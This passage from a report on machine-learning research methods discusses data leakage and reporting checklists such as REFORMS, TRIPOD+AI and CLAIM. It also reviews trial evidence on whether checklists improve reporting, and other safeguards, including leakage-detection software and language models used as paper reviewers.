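Kapoor and Narayanan designed the model info sheet, a documentation template specifically for leakage. They based it on model cards, on which developers record a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Model cards and the similar datasheets for datasets don't deal with leakage.

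By answering the info sheet's 21 questions, researchers make the three arguments that Kapoor and Narayanan find missing from most papers: that the test set stayed separate from the training data, that every input is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about. Researchers can justify several inputs together, such as a person's whole location history, but they must account for every input.

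The burden of proof is on the researcher. The hospital team would have to explain when it set the 200 test patients aside and what it had already done to the data by then, rather than just write that it had used a held-out test set.

Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheet on the four civil war papers and found that it would have detected every type of leakage in them. This is a weak test, because they already knew what was wrong. The researchers who had unknowingly inherited a leak from someone else's dataset could have filled in the sheet confidently and incorrectly.

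Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that outsiders can't verify the answers without the code and data, that wrong answers may falsely reassure reviewers, and that people with no machine learning experience may miss subtle leakage. They reply that a reviewer can challenge a specific wrong statement more easily than a paper that leaves the matter out.

### REFORMS

AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* distinguishes errors of execution during the analysis, such as leakage, from errors of interpretation, such as declaring a model ready for clinical use when nobody has tested it outside one setting. REFORMS (Reporting Standards for Machine Learning Based Science) covers both. It appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Science Advances* in 2024. It has 32 items in eight modules, with written guidance on each.

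The checklist covers machine-learning-based science in any field, but not research on new algorithms, commercial prediction, simulations or explanatory statistics. Kapoor and colleagues expect it to be less useful when a laboratory can check each of the model's proposals. They mean it to supplement a field's own rules.

The 19 developers came from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and health research. Kapoor and colleagues report that most had spoken at or organised a workshop on the reproducibility crisis. The developers listed the steps of a typical machine-learning project and checked the list's coverage against three earlier checklists, one from a machine-learning conference and two from medicine. They then met online, edited the list together and removed items that would apply to few studies. Finally, each developer separately marked unclear items.

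REFORMS came from a smaller and less formal process than is usual in medicine, where 200 people answered the second survey for TRIPOD+AI. Its developers also mostly agreed beforehand that there was a crisis, so their consensus doesn't show that other scientists would find the items reasonable. But they based the items on a broad review of documented errors, which matters more than the number of people who voted.

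The modules follow the order of a study: goals (3 items), computational reproducibility (5), data quality (7), preprocessing (3), modelling (6), leakage (3), metrics and uncertainty (3), and generalisability (2). Most of the seven assumptions behind a test score have at least one item of their own.

| Assumption | REFORMS items | What researchers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 5d, 6a, 6c | How they chose the final model, why every step used only training data, why each input is legitimate |
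| Independent test cases | 3e, 6b | The number of people as well as rows, and how they dealt with duplicates and related cases |
| No shortcuts | 3a and 8a, indirectly | Where the data came from, and evidence that the result holds elsewhere |
| Suitable inductive bias | 5b | Why they chose these types of model |
| Strong baselines | 5f | Why the comparisons are appropriate, including how they tuned the baselines |
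| Suitable metric and sample size | 3e, 7a–7c | The number of cases in each class, the reason for the metric, the uncertainty, and the reason for any statistical test |
| Right test population | 1a, 3b, 3g, 8a, 8b | The population of the claim, how the sample represents it, and where the findings may not hold |

The biggest gap is in the coverage of shortcuts. The guidance on item 8a mentions them as a threat, but no item requires a check such as training a network on the background alone. Item 5b is also weak on inductive bias. Its guidance covers accuracy and interpretability, but not whether the model's built-in assumptions suit the data.

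Item 8b is unusual in requiring researchers to name the contexts in which they do not expect their findings to hold. The hospital team might write that it does not expect its score to carry over to a hospital with different scanners. This takes one sentence and makes it harder to claim otherwise in a press release.

The reproducibility module covers the data, the code, the computing equipment, the instructions and a script that regenerates every result. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to provide these on publication, because promises to share them later are unreliable. They cite a study of 1,792 papers in open-access journals whose authors had promised to share data on request, in which the investigators could not get the data for 93% of the papers. If the data are private, a team can release an artificial dataset that imitates the real one. Kapoor and colleagues concede that providing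 the script is demanding and sometimes impossible.

The checklist also doesn't require every study to answer every item. Researchers and referees decide which items are relevant. A checklist for all fields needs some flexibility, but this also lets a team skip the item it would find most awkward to answer.

### Medical guidelines by type of study

Medical researchers have separate instruments for different types of study.

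| Instrument | Type of study | Current version | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Developing or testing a prediction model | April 2024, 27 items | Researchers give details of the full model so that others can test it |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging a prediction model | March 2025, 34 questions | Separate judgements of how researchers built the model and how they tested it |
| CLAIM | AI for medical images | May 2024, 44 items | Researchers state the level at which training and test data are separate, such as patient or image |
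| STARD-AI | Accuracy of a diagnostic test | September 2025, 40 items | Researchers state whether the data match the patients the test is for |
| DECIDE-AI | First use in real care | May 2022, 17 AI-specific and 10 general items | Emphasis on safety and on how people use the system |
| SPIRIT-AI | Plan for a clinical trial | 2020, 15 items added to SPIRIT | The plan covers how staff will handle the system's input data |
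| CONSORT-AI | Report of a clinical trial | September 2020, 14 items added to CONSORT | The report analyses the system's errors |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Language models in healthcare | January 2025 | A "living" document that its developers keep revising |

TRIPOD+AI replaces a 2015 guideline written mainly for regression models, and applies equally to regression models and deep networks. Its developers began with 65 candidate items and surveyed experts in two rounds, keeping items that at least 70% rated desirable or essential. An item on involving patients and the public in the research got 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion, and it is now item 19.

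Several items cover problems from earlier sections. Teams that balanced their classes must state how they did so and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. Teams must also report confidence intervals and compare the development data with the test data. Item 22 covers the model itself, which can be provided as a formula, code or a service that others can query, so that outsiders can run it on their own patients. But the item allows restrictions on access, so a company could apparently comply by stating that its model is proprietary.

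Reviewers using *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) answer questions about a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. It replaces a 2019 tool that had 20 questions. The main change is that reviewers now assess the quality of a model's development (16 questions) separately from the risk of bias in its evaluation (18 questions). If a team trains a network on far too few patients but tests it properly on 5,000 patients at other hospitals, the development is poor, but readers can trust the test results, which will probably show poor performance.

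The questions on evaluation include whether the researchers avoided leakage and whether they repeated every step of model development inside the cross-validation. The demonstration that reached a near-perfect score on random numbers would fail the second requirement, because its features were selected before cross-validation. The questions also include whether researchers who balanced the classes for training tested the model on data with the original balance.

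CLAIM's developers discourage the word "validation" because some researchers use it for tuning a model and others for testing it. Collins and colleagues write "evaluation" instead for the same reason. A "validation AUC" of 0.95 could be the inflated score that a team used to pick its best network, or the result of a test at another hospital. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* lists CLAIM's item on the level of separation, which would show whether a team had split its data by scan or by patient.

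STARD-AI extends a general guideline for diagnostic tests. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added or changed 18 items after consulting more than 240 people. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol, counts 14 of these as new and four as revised. Under the guideline, researchers who test a system on an independent dataset have to assess how that dataset differs from their own. They also have to state whether the system's outputs are stored for later auditing.

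Completed checklists make gaps in reporting easier to find. One team's form, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, lists where most items appear in the paper, but the spaces for the intended sample size, the study's registration and the availability of data and code are empty. A reader can see these gaps on the form in a minute, but would have to read the whole paper to find them there.

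DECIDE-AI covers the stage between laboratory tests and large trials. Vasey (2022) notes that many systems look promising on stored data but few have yet been shown to benefit patients. Small studies in real care can reveal whether a system is safe and whether doctors understand its output. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI cover the trial itself. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the added items include the version of the algorithm and how people interact with it. The version matters because a company may update its software halfway through a trial.

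Language models don't fit these guidelines well. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that a language model can give different answers to the same question, and that its training data are so large that it is hard to know whether the test cases are new to it. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, plan to keep revising their guideline as the field changes, so researchers should record which version they followed.

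### Other fields and journals

DOME is a set of recommendations for biologists, named after data, optimisation, model and evaluation. *DOME Registry* describes a registry that puts them into practice. It notes that most machine-learning papers in biology have no laboratory experiment to confirm their predictions, so the computational test is the only evidence for them.

Kapoor and colleagues observe that many other fields have no fixed standard for machine learning, so they wrote REFORMS for all of them. Studies differ in how much of it they need. A chemist who claims that a network can predict the properties of new molecules needs nearly all of it, while a materials scientist who uses a network to choose which alloys to make next, and then measures them, needs much less. The guidance on item 6b refers ecologists to methods for splitting data that are related in space, time or within groups.

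Practice guides are useful earlier in a project than reporting guidelines. The guide by Lones, one of the developers of REFORMS, is for academic researchers and covers a project from before the first model is built to the final report. For example, it explains why researchers shouldn't keep reusing the test set, whereas a reporting guideline would only require them to disclose that they had. The Metrics Reloaded recommendations give similar guidance on choosing metrics. *Machine Learning Applications in Population and Public Health* is a more specialised guide, with advice on equity, consent and the early stages of model development as well as technical matters.

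Journals' own requirements mostly concern sharing data and code. Kapoor and colleagues describe a widely used scheme, the Transparency and Openness Promotion standards, with three levels of strictness:

1. Authors state whether their data and code are available and, if so, how to get them.
2. Authors put them in a trusted repository by the time of publication.
3. The journal checks before publication that they produce the reported results.

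As of 2023, several social science journals used a separate standard for data and code, and *Nature Methods* reviewed the code of papers that supplied it. Some journals required checklists, usually designed for a particular discipline rather than for machine learning. Major machine-learning conferences had their own checklists, but these had no item on the population that a scientific claim is about.

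Meeting even the strictest of the three levels shows only that the code reproduces the published numbers, so the civil war papers might well have met it.

### Applying REFORMS to a flawed study

Suppose a hospital team has three scans from each of 400 patients, 80 of whom are ill. The team trains a network designed for photographs, reports an AUC of 0.96, and concludes that scans can reveal the disease in the general population. The study has nine faults, and the table shows whether a truthfully completed REFORMS form would expose each one.

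| Fault | Items | Would the form expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The team split scans, not patients | 3e, 6b | Yes |
| It kept the best of 40 networks on the test set | 5d, 6a | Yes |
| The baseline was an untuned regression on age alone | 5f | Yes |
| It gave no confidence interval | 7b | Yes |
| All the patients came from one hospital | 1a, 3b, 3g | Yes |
| The inputs included a drug that doctors prescribe after the diagnosis | 6c | Only if somebody checks when doctors prescribe it |
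| The network's built-in assumptions did not suit the scans | 5b | Probably not |
| Nurses scanned most ill patients with a portable machine | none directly | Probably not |
| Some patients appeared twice under different hospital numbers | 6b | No, because the team didn't know |

The faults in the first five rows all come from the team's own decisions, so the team can report them if it answers honestly. The most serious is splitting the data by scan instead of by patient. With 80% of the scans used for training, about 96% of the test scans would have another scan of the same patient in the training set. Under item 3e, the team would report 1,200 scans from 400 patients, and a careful referee would then ask whether it had split the data by scan or by patient.

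The team could still give answers that are true but useless. For item 6b, it might write that no scan appears in both sets. The guidance gives the example of keeping a patient's samples together, so a referee who has read it would know to ask again. For item 6c, the team might write that all inputs come from routine medical records, without mentioning the drug. A doctor who treats the disease would notice the problem if the paper listed the inputs, but a computer scientist might not.

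Item 5b is equally easy to answer by saying that other researchers use the same network for medical images. Only an experiment, such as retraining without the spatial detail, would show whether the network suited these scans.

A study could follow REFORMS and still miss the problem with the portable machine, because item 3a covers the source and collection of data separately for the training and test sets. A random split puts portable scans in both sets, so the two look alike even if ill and healthy patients were scanned on different machines. Item 3f requires studies to report the share of missing data separately for ill and healthy patients, but no item requires them to report equipment that way.

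STARD-AI requires researchers to describe the devices and protocols they used, so the portable machine should at least appear in the paper. PROBAST+AI has reviewers answer whether researchers assessed the predictors in a similar way for all participants, and a reviewer who knew about the machine would have to say no.

No form would reveal the duplicated patients, because the team would sincerely give the wrong answer. An outsider with the real records might find them by comparing dates of birth. If the team released an artificial dataset to protect privacy, the outsider could run the code but probably wouldn't find the duplicates, since the artificial patients would not correspond to real ones.

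A form is also more useful early in a study. Kapoor and colleagues intend researchers to use REFORMS from the planning stage. If this team had read item 6b before splitting the data, it could have split by patient with little extra work. After writing the paper, the team would have to give up its AUC of 0.96 to answer honestly, which is a strong reason to answer vaguely.

### Overlap and attempts to merge

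A study of a network that detects tumours on scans could fall under CLAIM, STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI at once. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* separates the last two by purpose. STARD-AI suits a system that detects root fractures on dental X-rays, and TRIPOD+AI suits a model that predicts how a lesion will behave. Many papers do both, so their authors would have to report much of the same information in two formats.

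The number of guidelines keeps growing. Cardiologists have their own imaging checklist, which *PRIME 2.0* (Kagiyama, Tokodi and Hathaway, 2025) recently extended to language models. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* describes another, still in development, for interview-based and other qualitative research that uses language models. Some of this growth is justified, because cardiologists and sociologists face different problems. But a researcher new to machine learning may not know which checklist to choose, and a referee can't be familiar with all of them.

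Some developers have merged existing lists. TRIPOD+AI covers both regression and machine learning, with candidate items taken from CLAIM, CONSORT-AI and several other guidelines. Others look for items that many guidelines share. *AI in Healthcare* describes a review that treated an item as universal if at least half of the guidelines recommended it, or at least half of those developed systematically. These items include describing the model's type, training and performance, and discussing limitations. They are a useful minimum for a field with no guideline, but they tend to be general. The hospital team could satisfy them without revealing that it had split its data by scan.

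*Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, from October 2026, keeps the existing instruments, directs reviewers to the right ones for the study's task, and has them assess reporting and risk of bias separately. For diagnostic tests, reviewers assess risk of bias with QUADAS-3, the counterpart of PROBAST+AI. Rutjes (2026) explains in *QUADAS-3* that reviewers now judge each estimate separately instead of the whole study. This suits papers that report both an internal score affected by data leakage and a sound external one, but it gives reviewers more work.

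Researchers can combine standards rather than wait for a single one. None of the 27 TRIPOD+AI items mentions leakage by name, and the item on dividing the data doesn't specify whether to divide it by patient or by scan. A medical team could follow TRIPOD+AI and add the three leakage items from REFORMS, which would take perhaps a page.

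## Whether checklists work, and other safeguards

A checklist can catch an error in a finished paper only if the authors fill it in, they answer accurately, their answers reveal the error, and a reviewer acts on them. If each step worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, the checklist would catch only $0.7^4$, or 24%, of errors. A team that reads the checklist before its analysis can skip most of these steps by correcting its own plan. Most of the evidence concerns checklists used on finished papers.

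### How much researchers report

Studies from before the current guidelines left out a great deal. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, checked the same 152 medical studies they had rated for risk of bias. The median study fully reported 38.7% of the applicable items in TRIPOD, the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI, and only five studies reported following TRIPOD. The scoring was strict, because a study got credit for an item only if it covered every part. For example, 91% of the studies reported internal validation, but only 14.5% fully covered the model-building item that includes it.

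Reporting looks better in medical imaging. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak, Köse and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 reviews that had scored papers against the 42 items of the checklist's 2020 version, with 1,458 study evaluations in total. In the 26 reviews with usable scores, papers reported an average of 25 items (median 26). In the 18 reviews that allowed for items that didn't apply, papers reported an average of 63% of the applicable items (median 66%). The team also analysed 421 papers individually and found a median of 68%.

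Papers published after CLAIM appeared reported a larger share of the applicable items than earlier ones, but Koçak and colleagues found no upward trend from 2020 onwards. If the checklist were gradually changing reporting habits, that share should have kept rising. Results are more encouraging in one specialty, where *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* found that CLAIM scores rose over the years across 325 studies.

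At least half of the 421 papers left out how they handled missing data, how they chose the sample size, how uncertain their results were, and which cases the model got wrong. One checklist item covers whether training and test data are separate by patient or only by image, and the people scoring the papers marked it "not applicable" for at least half of them. This may be partly because some datasets have only one image per patient, but the question matters for nearly any study that splits its data. The scores are also uncertain, because only 3 of the 28 reviews with more than one reader measured how well the readers agreed.

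No comparable figures exist yet for TRIPOD+AI. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, published by de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues in late 2025, presents a scoring tool for the guideline, with 37 main items divided into 136 elements. The team piloted the tool but did not use it to survey the literature, so it can't yet show whether reporting has improved.

Researchers in newer fields are repeating old omissions. Some now use language models to screen articles and extract data for systematic reviews. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026), examined 229 studies that tested this on 440 tasks. A team that rewrites its prompt until the model does well on the test articles is selecting on test data, even though it trains nothing. The simple protection is to lock the test set away before working on the prompt, but studies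 reported doing so for only one of the 440 tasks. Some teams may have done it without saying so. Lai and colleagues still rated about 61% of their assessments as low risk, which is generous if nobody can tell whether the test set stayed separate.

### Whether the answers are true

Authors who say they followed a guideline often haven't. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* reviewed 250 animal studies from 2018. In 18 of them, the authors claimed to comply with ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for such experiments, but none fully complied. Three of the 18 papers included a completed checklist, and the reviewers found contradictions between the checklists and the papers.

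The largest collection of checklist answers comes from computer science. EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, published the forms for its 2025 papers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 of these papers. Authors who answer "no" to a question have to explain why, but in the main conference, 44.9% of these explanations were empty or too brief to be useful. About 6% of the forms contained contradictions. For example, some authors said they ran no experiments but then said where the paper describes their experiments.

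Jinnath and Zhao conclude that many authors fill in the form carelessly. The form's design is partly at fault, since software could easily reject contradictory answers, and a short explanation can also be honest. Because the questions mostly concern ethics, data and computing, the result shows how people treat a compulsory form but doesn't establish how truthfully they would answer a question about leakage.

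Reviewers at machine-learning and language-processing conferences seem to make limited use of checklist answers. At NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, 34% of reviewers in 2019 said the answers had helped them evaluate the paper, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020). Reviewers at language-processing conferences accepted papers more often when the checklists had more "yes" answers, but *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) suggests that they were judging the papers and not the checklists. Careful teams probably write better papers and can also answer "yes" to more questions.

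### What randomised trials found

Medical journals have tested several ways of getting authors to follow reporting guidelines. In the largest trial, *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), *PLOS ONE* requested a completed ARRIVE checklist from a random half of the authors submitting animal studies. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials, one on reports of clinical trials and another on plans for them, in which the researchers emailed reviewers a list of the ten most important items that authors often report badly.

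Two teams offered authors more help. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave authors a template containing the guideline's items before they wrote the paper. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had an expert check each paper against eight items from its checklist and send the authors specific requests.

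| Trial | Papers | Reporting with the intervention | Reporting without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | 1,689 submitted | 1 of 38 sub-items improved, to 74% | 52% for that sub-item |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | 243 published | 69.3% of ten items | 66.6% |
| Speich and colleagues, trial plans | 178 published | 46.1% of ten items | 45.6% |
| Struthers and colleagues | 37 completed | 57% of items | 50% |
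| Blanco and colleagues | 24 submitted | 7.0 of 8 items | 5.7 of 8 items |

Only the expert's check clearly worked. The trial was small, and the team had to estimate the final scores of six rejected papers, but the 95% confidence interval for the improvement, from 0.3 to 2.6 items, excludes zero. The templates may have helped a little. Of the 130 authors who joined that trial, only 37 sent in a manuscript, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. In an earlier trial, COBWEB, a similar writing aid improved students' reports in a supervised session. WebCONSORT, which 46 journals offered to authors after submission, showed no benefit, though *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* reports that the team had to exclude many wrongly registered studies, which reduced precision.

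The *PLOS ONE* trial may have failed because nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. Hair and colleagues cite a study of ten *Nature* journals whose editors made a different checklist compulsory. Reporting at those journals improved relative to other journals, although the journals were not randomly assigned.

The expert in the successful trial needed 87 minutes per paper for a proper check. At that rate, a journal with 1,000 such papers a year would need about 1,450 hours, or most of one full-time job. A large publisher could afford this. It is unknown whether a similar check for leakage would work, because it would need a different kind of expert.

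### Better reporting or better research?

None of these trials was about machine learning, and all of them measured what papers reported, not whether the research was sound. The nearest thing to evidence on soundness is *TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020), which compared 32 prediction papers published in seven leading medical journals before TRIPOD with 38 published after it.

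The share of TRIPOD items that papers reported barely changed, from 74% to 76%, but methods improved. The share of papers that assessed calibration rose from 66% to 87%, and the share using multiple imputation, a recommended way of handling missing data, rose from 38% to 50%. These improvements are hard to credit to TRIPOD, because papers that cited it reported no more of its items than papers that didn't, and statistical practice may have been improving anyway. The mix of papers had also changed, with diagnostic models falling from 41% to 11% of the total. There is therefore almost no direct evidence that a checklist has made research more valid, in machine learning or in medicine generally.

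Critics also object that a bad study can score well. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of models that detect inflammation around dental implants, found an average CLAIM compliance of 73.3%, above the average for imaging as a whole. None of the studies had tested its model on outside data, so the compliance figure would be a very misleading measure of their quality.

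One reply is that reviewers can't assess a design that the paper doesn't describe. Good reporting and good design tend to go together. In *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection*, studies with a low risk of bias reported 84% of the items on another imaging checklist, while the others reported 63%. But the link is partly circular, because reviewers can hardly give a low-risk rating to a study that omits the details they need. None of the studies said they had used that checklist, so it can't have caused the difference.

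The objection about errors that only the code reveals is harder to answer, as the civil war papers show. A checklist can at least prompt authors to look for such errors while planning. Using one this way takes little effort, and evidence that it works is lacking mainly because trials are lacking.

### What other safeguards cover

Researchers have proposed several safeguards that rely less on authors' accounts of their own work. Each helps ensure that some of the seven assumptions behind a test score hold.

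| Safeguard | What it can protect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared code and data that others inspect | Leakage, related cases, baselines, metric and uncertainty | Test population, and shortcuts and inductive bias unless somebody runs new experiments |
| Blind contest | Use of test labels, baselines, metric, and inductive bias if many designs compete | Shortcuts, test population, and any related cases or illegitimate inputs that the organiser overlooks |
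| Registered protocol | Choice of model, baselines, metric and sample size | Shortcuts, inductive bias, test population, related cases, and leaks that nobody notices in the plan |
| Leakage-detection software | Leaks and some duplicates that are visible in the code | Illegitimate inputs, most related cases and the other five assumptions |
| Guided tool for beginners | Leaks from doing steps in the wrong order, and possibly the choice of metric | Nearly everything that depends on where the data came from |
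| Language model as reviewer | Any assumption, if the paper or code shows the fault | Faults that leave no trace in either |
| Mixed teams and training | Any assumption that somebody on the team knows how to check | Whatever the team doesn't think of |

### Code, contests and protocols

Shared code is the best remedy for the errors that checklists miss, but only if someone reads the code as well as rerunning it. Luo and colleagues' automated reviewer did much better with the code and logs than with the paper alone, and the experiment is worth repeating with human reviewers.

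The usual obstacle to checking a study is that its code or data isn't available. Only five of the stroke studies shared their code. AI agents should make it much easier to rerun an analysis, but they can't supply missing data.

Contestants in a blind contest can't use the test labels directly to choose a model. The low accuracies in the depression contest suggest how much this can matter, while CASP shows that a method can still do well under blind testing. Neither comparison isolates the effect of blind testing, and the depression contest also had far more patients than the small studies.

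Hiding the test set gives less protection if contestants can submit many times, because they learn a little about it from each score. Roth cites an experiment in which Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by the original method, and every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Roth blames years of reuse, but the new photographs may also have been harder. The "reusable holdout", proposed by Dwork and colleagues in 2015, adds random noise to the scores so that contestants learn little about any single test case. The organiser can also allow only one submission. Neither precaution helps if the hidden patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, with the same portable machine.

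A registered report is a stricter form of preregistration. A journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, which also removes the incentive to hide a poor score. Registration helps readers too. Hair and colleagues had published the plan for their *PLOS ONE* trial, so they had to list every outcome they couldn't measure as intended, and readers can check that list.

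Protocols are still rare in this kind of research. Registration and access to the protocol were each missing from most imaging papers, and the studies of language models for systematic reviews scored only 0.12 out of 1 for protocol information. Roth used a weaker version, writing down predictions for 13 of the leakage experiments before collecting data but not registering them. Ten of the predictions were right. A public registry would have let readers check the timing, which they now have to take on trust.

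### Software that finds or blocks leakage

Leakage detectors analyze a program without running it. They label each table as training or test data, track the labels through every operation, and warn if information from the two mixes. Roth describes one by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025) that checks data-science notebooks with 93% precision, so about 93 of every 100 warnings are correct. Precision doesn't measure how many leaks the tool misses. If it gave 100 warnings and 93 were correct, its precision would be 93% even if the notebooks contained 300 leaks.

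Such a tool can detect that a program rescales the data before splitting it, but not that a researcher picked the genes in a spreadsheet a year earlier, or that doctors prescribe a certain drug only after the diagnosis. It may therefore be best at finding the kind of preprocessing errors that were nearly harmless in Roth's experiments. A related tool, an extension of Leakage Detector, also uses a language model to suggest corrections, which somebody still has to check.

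Other software blocks errors instead of looking for them. Roth proposes a system that lets a researcher score a model on the test set only once per session. The limit is meant to prevent selection on test data, one of the more harmful errors in those experiments. However, a determined or forgetful researcher could presumably start another session.

Guided tools are meant for people who don't yet know which steps an analysis needs. In *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026), Detjen, Finster and colleagues tested two of these tools on 18 beginners, most with technical training. They first planned a model to predict strokes, using any help they liked, including ChatGPT. They then revised their plans with mlguide, a tool that recommends methods based on published evidence.

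The researchers had planted several traps in the data. They had added 100 duplicate rows and a column showing whether the patient was alive three months after the stroke, which was blank for everybody who hadn't had one. They had also removed body mass index values in a pattern, so that a missing value meant the patient had had a stroke.

After using mlguide, participants were better at choosing and ordering the main steps. Their average score rose from 5.7 to 7.8, and the more experienced participants gained most. Their answers to questions about specific methods, such as how to split the data or which metric to use, did not improve significantly. The higher average score may not be due to the tool, because everyone worked without it first and then had another half hour to think while using it.

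The second tool, AI Sandbox, lets users build an analysis by connecting boxes on a screen. Participants found it more enjoyable than writing code in Google Colab, but no less work. It makes users split the data first, which prevents some leaks but would not remove the duplicate rows or the survival column. Detjen and colleagues did not test whether the finished models contained fewer errors. Domain researchers with no technical training might benefit more or less than these participants did.

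### Language models as reviewers

Language models could check far more papers than human experts have time for. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six models the paper on drone gestures, whose 99% accuracy came from a random split of six people's data. All six models identified the random split as a flaw.

This shows that the models can recognise a common error from the text of a paper, but it is very little evidence of how often they would. If a model catches the only flawed paper it sees, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The six models are also not independent tests, because they learned from much of the same text and all read the same paper.

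The test was also easy. Varga did not tell the models about the existing criticism, but asked them whether the method was free of leakage and directed them to the learning curves and the table of errors. The test included no sound paper for comparison, so a program that always answered "leakage" would have done just as well. Some answers also relied on the nearly equal training and test accuracies, though one included the caveat that these were not conclusive. Nobody has confirmed the leak in the original code.

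A useful test would give a model a mix of papers with confirmed leaks and sound papers on similar subjects, and ask for a general review without mentioning leakage. False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted papers have leakage, and a model flags 90% of those and 20% of the sound ones. An editor would get 270 warnings, 180 of them wrong. The warnings could still save work if an expert checked each one, but rejecting papers because of a warning alone would be unfair. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but no model can find a fact that is missing from both the paper and the code.

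### Training and collaboration

People still need to check for faults such as the portable machine, because no form or program can help until somebody knows about them. The evidence on training is as thin as that on mixed teams. Blanco's expert had worked on reporting guidelines for two years, so the success of that trial is better evidence for expertise than for a short course.

Hair and colleagues needed many volunteers to judge papers for the *PLOS ONE* trial, so they trained them with an online course built around ten papers with agreed answers. Volunteers qualified only after scoring at least 80% on three papers in a row, with no mistakes on the most important questions. A course on leakage could follow this model, using the civil war papers with their code and known errors. Researchers could give the course to a random half of a group of doctoral students, then check everyone's next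 analysis to see whether training prevents errors or only helps people recognise them.
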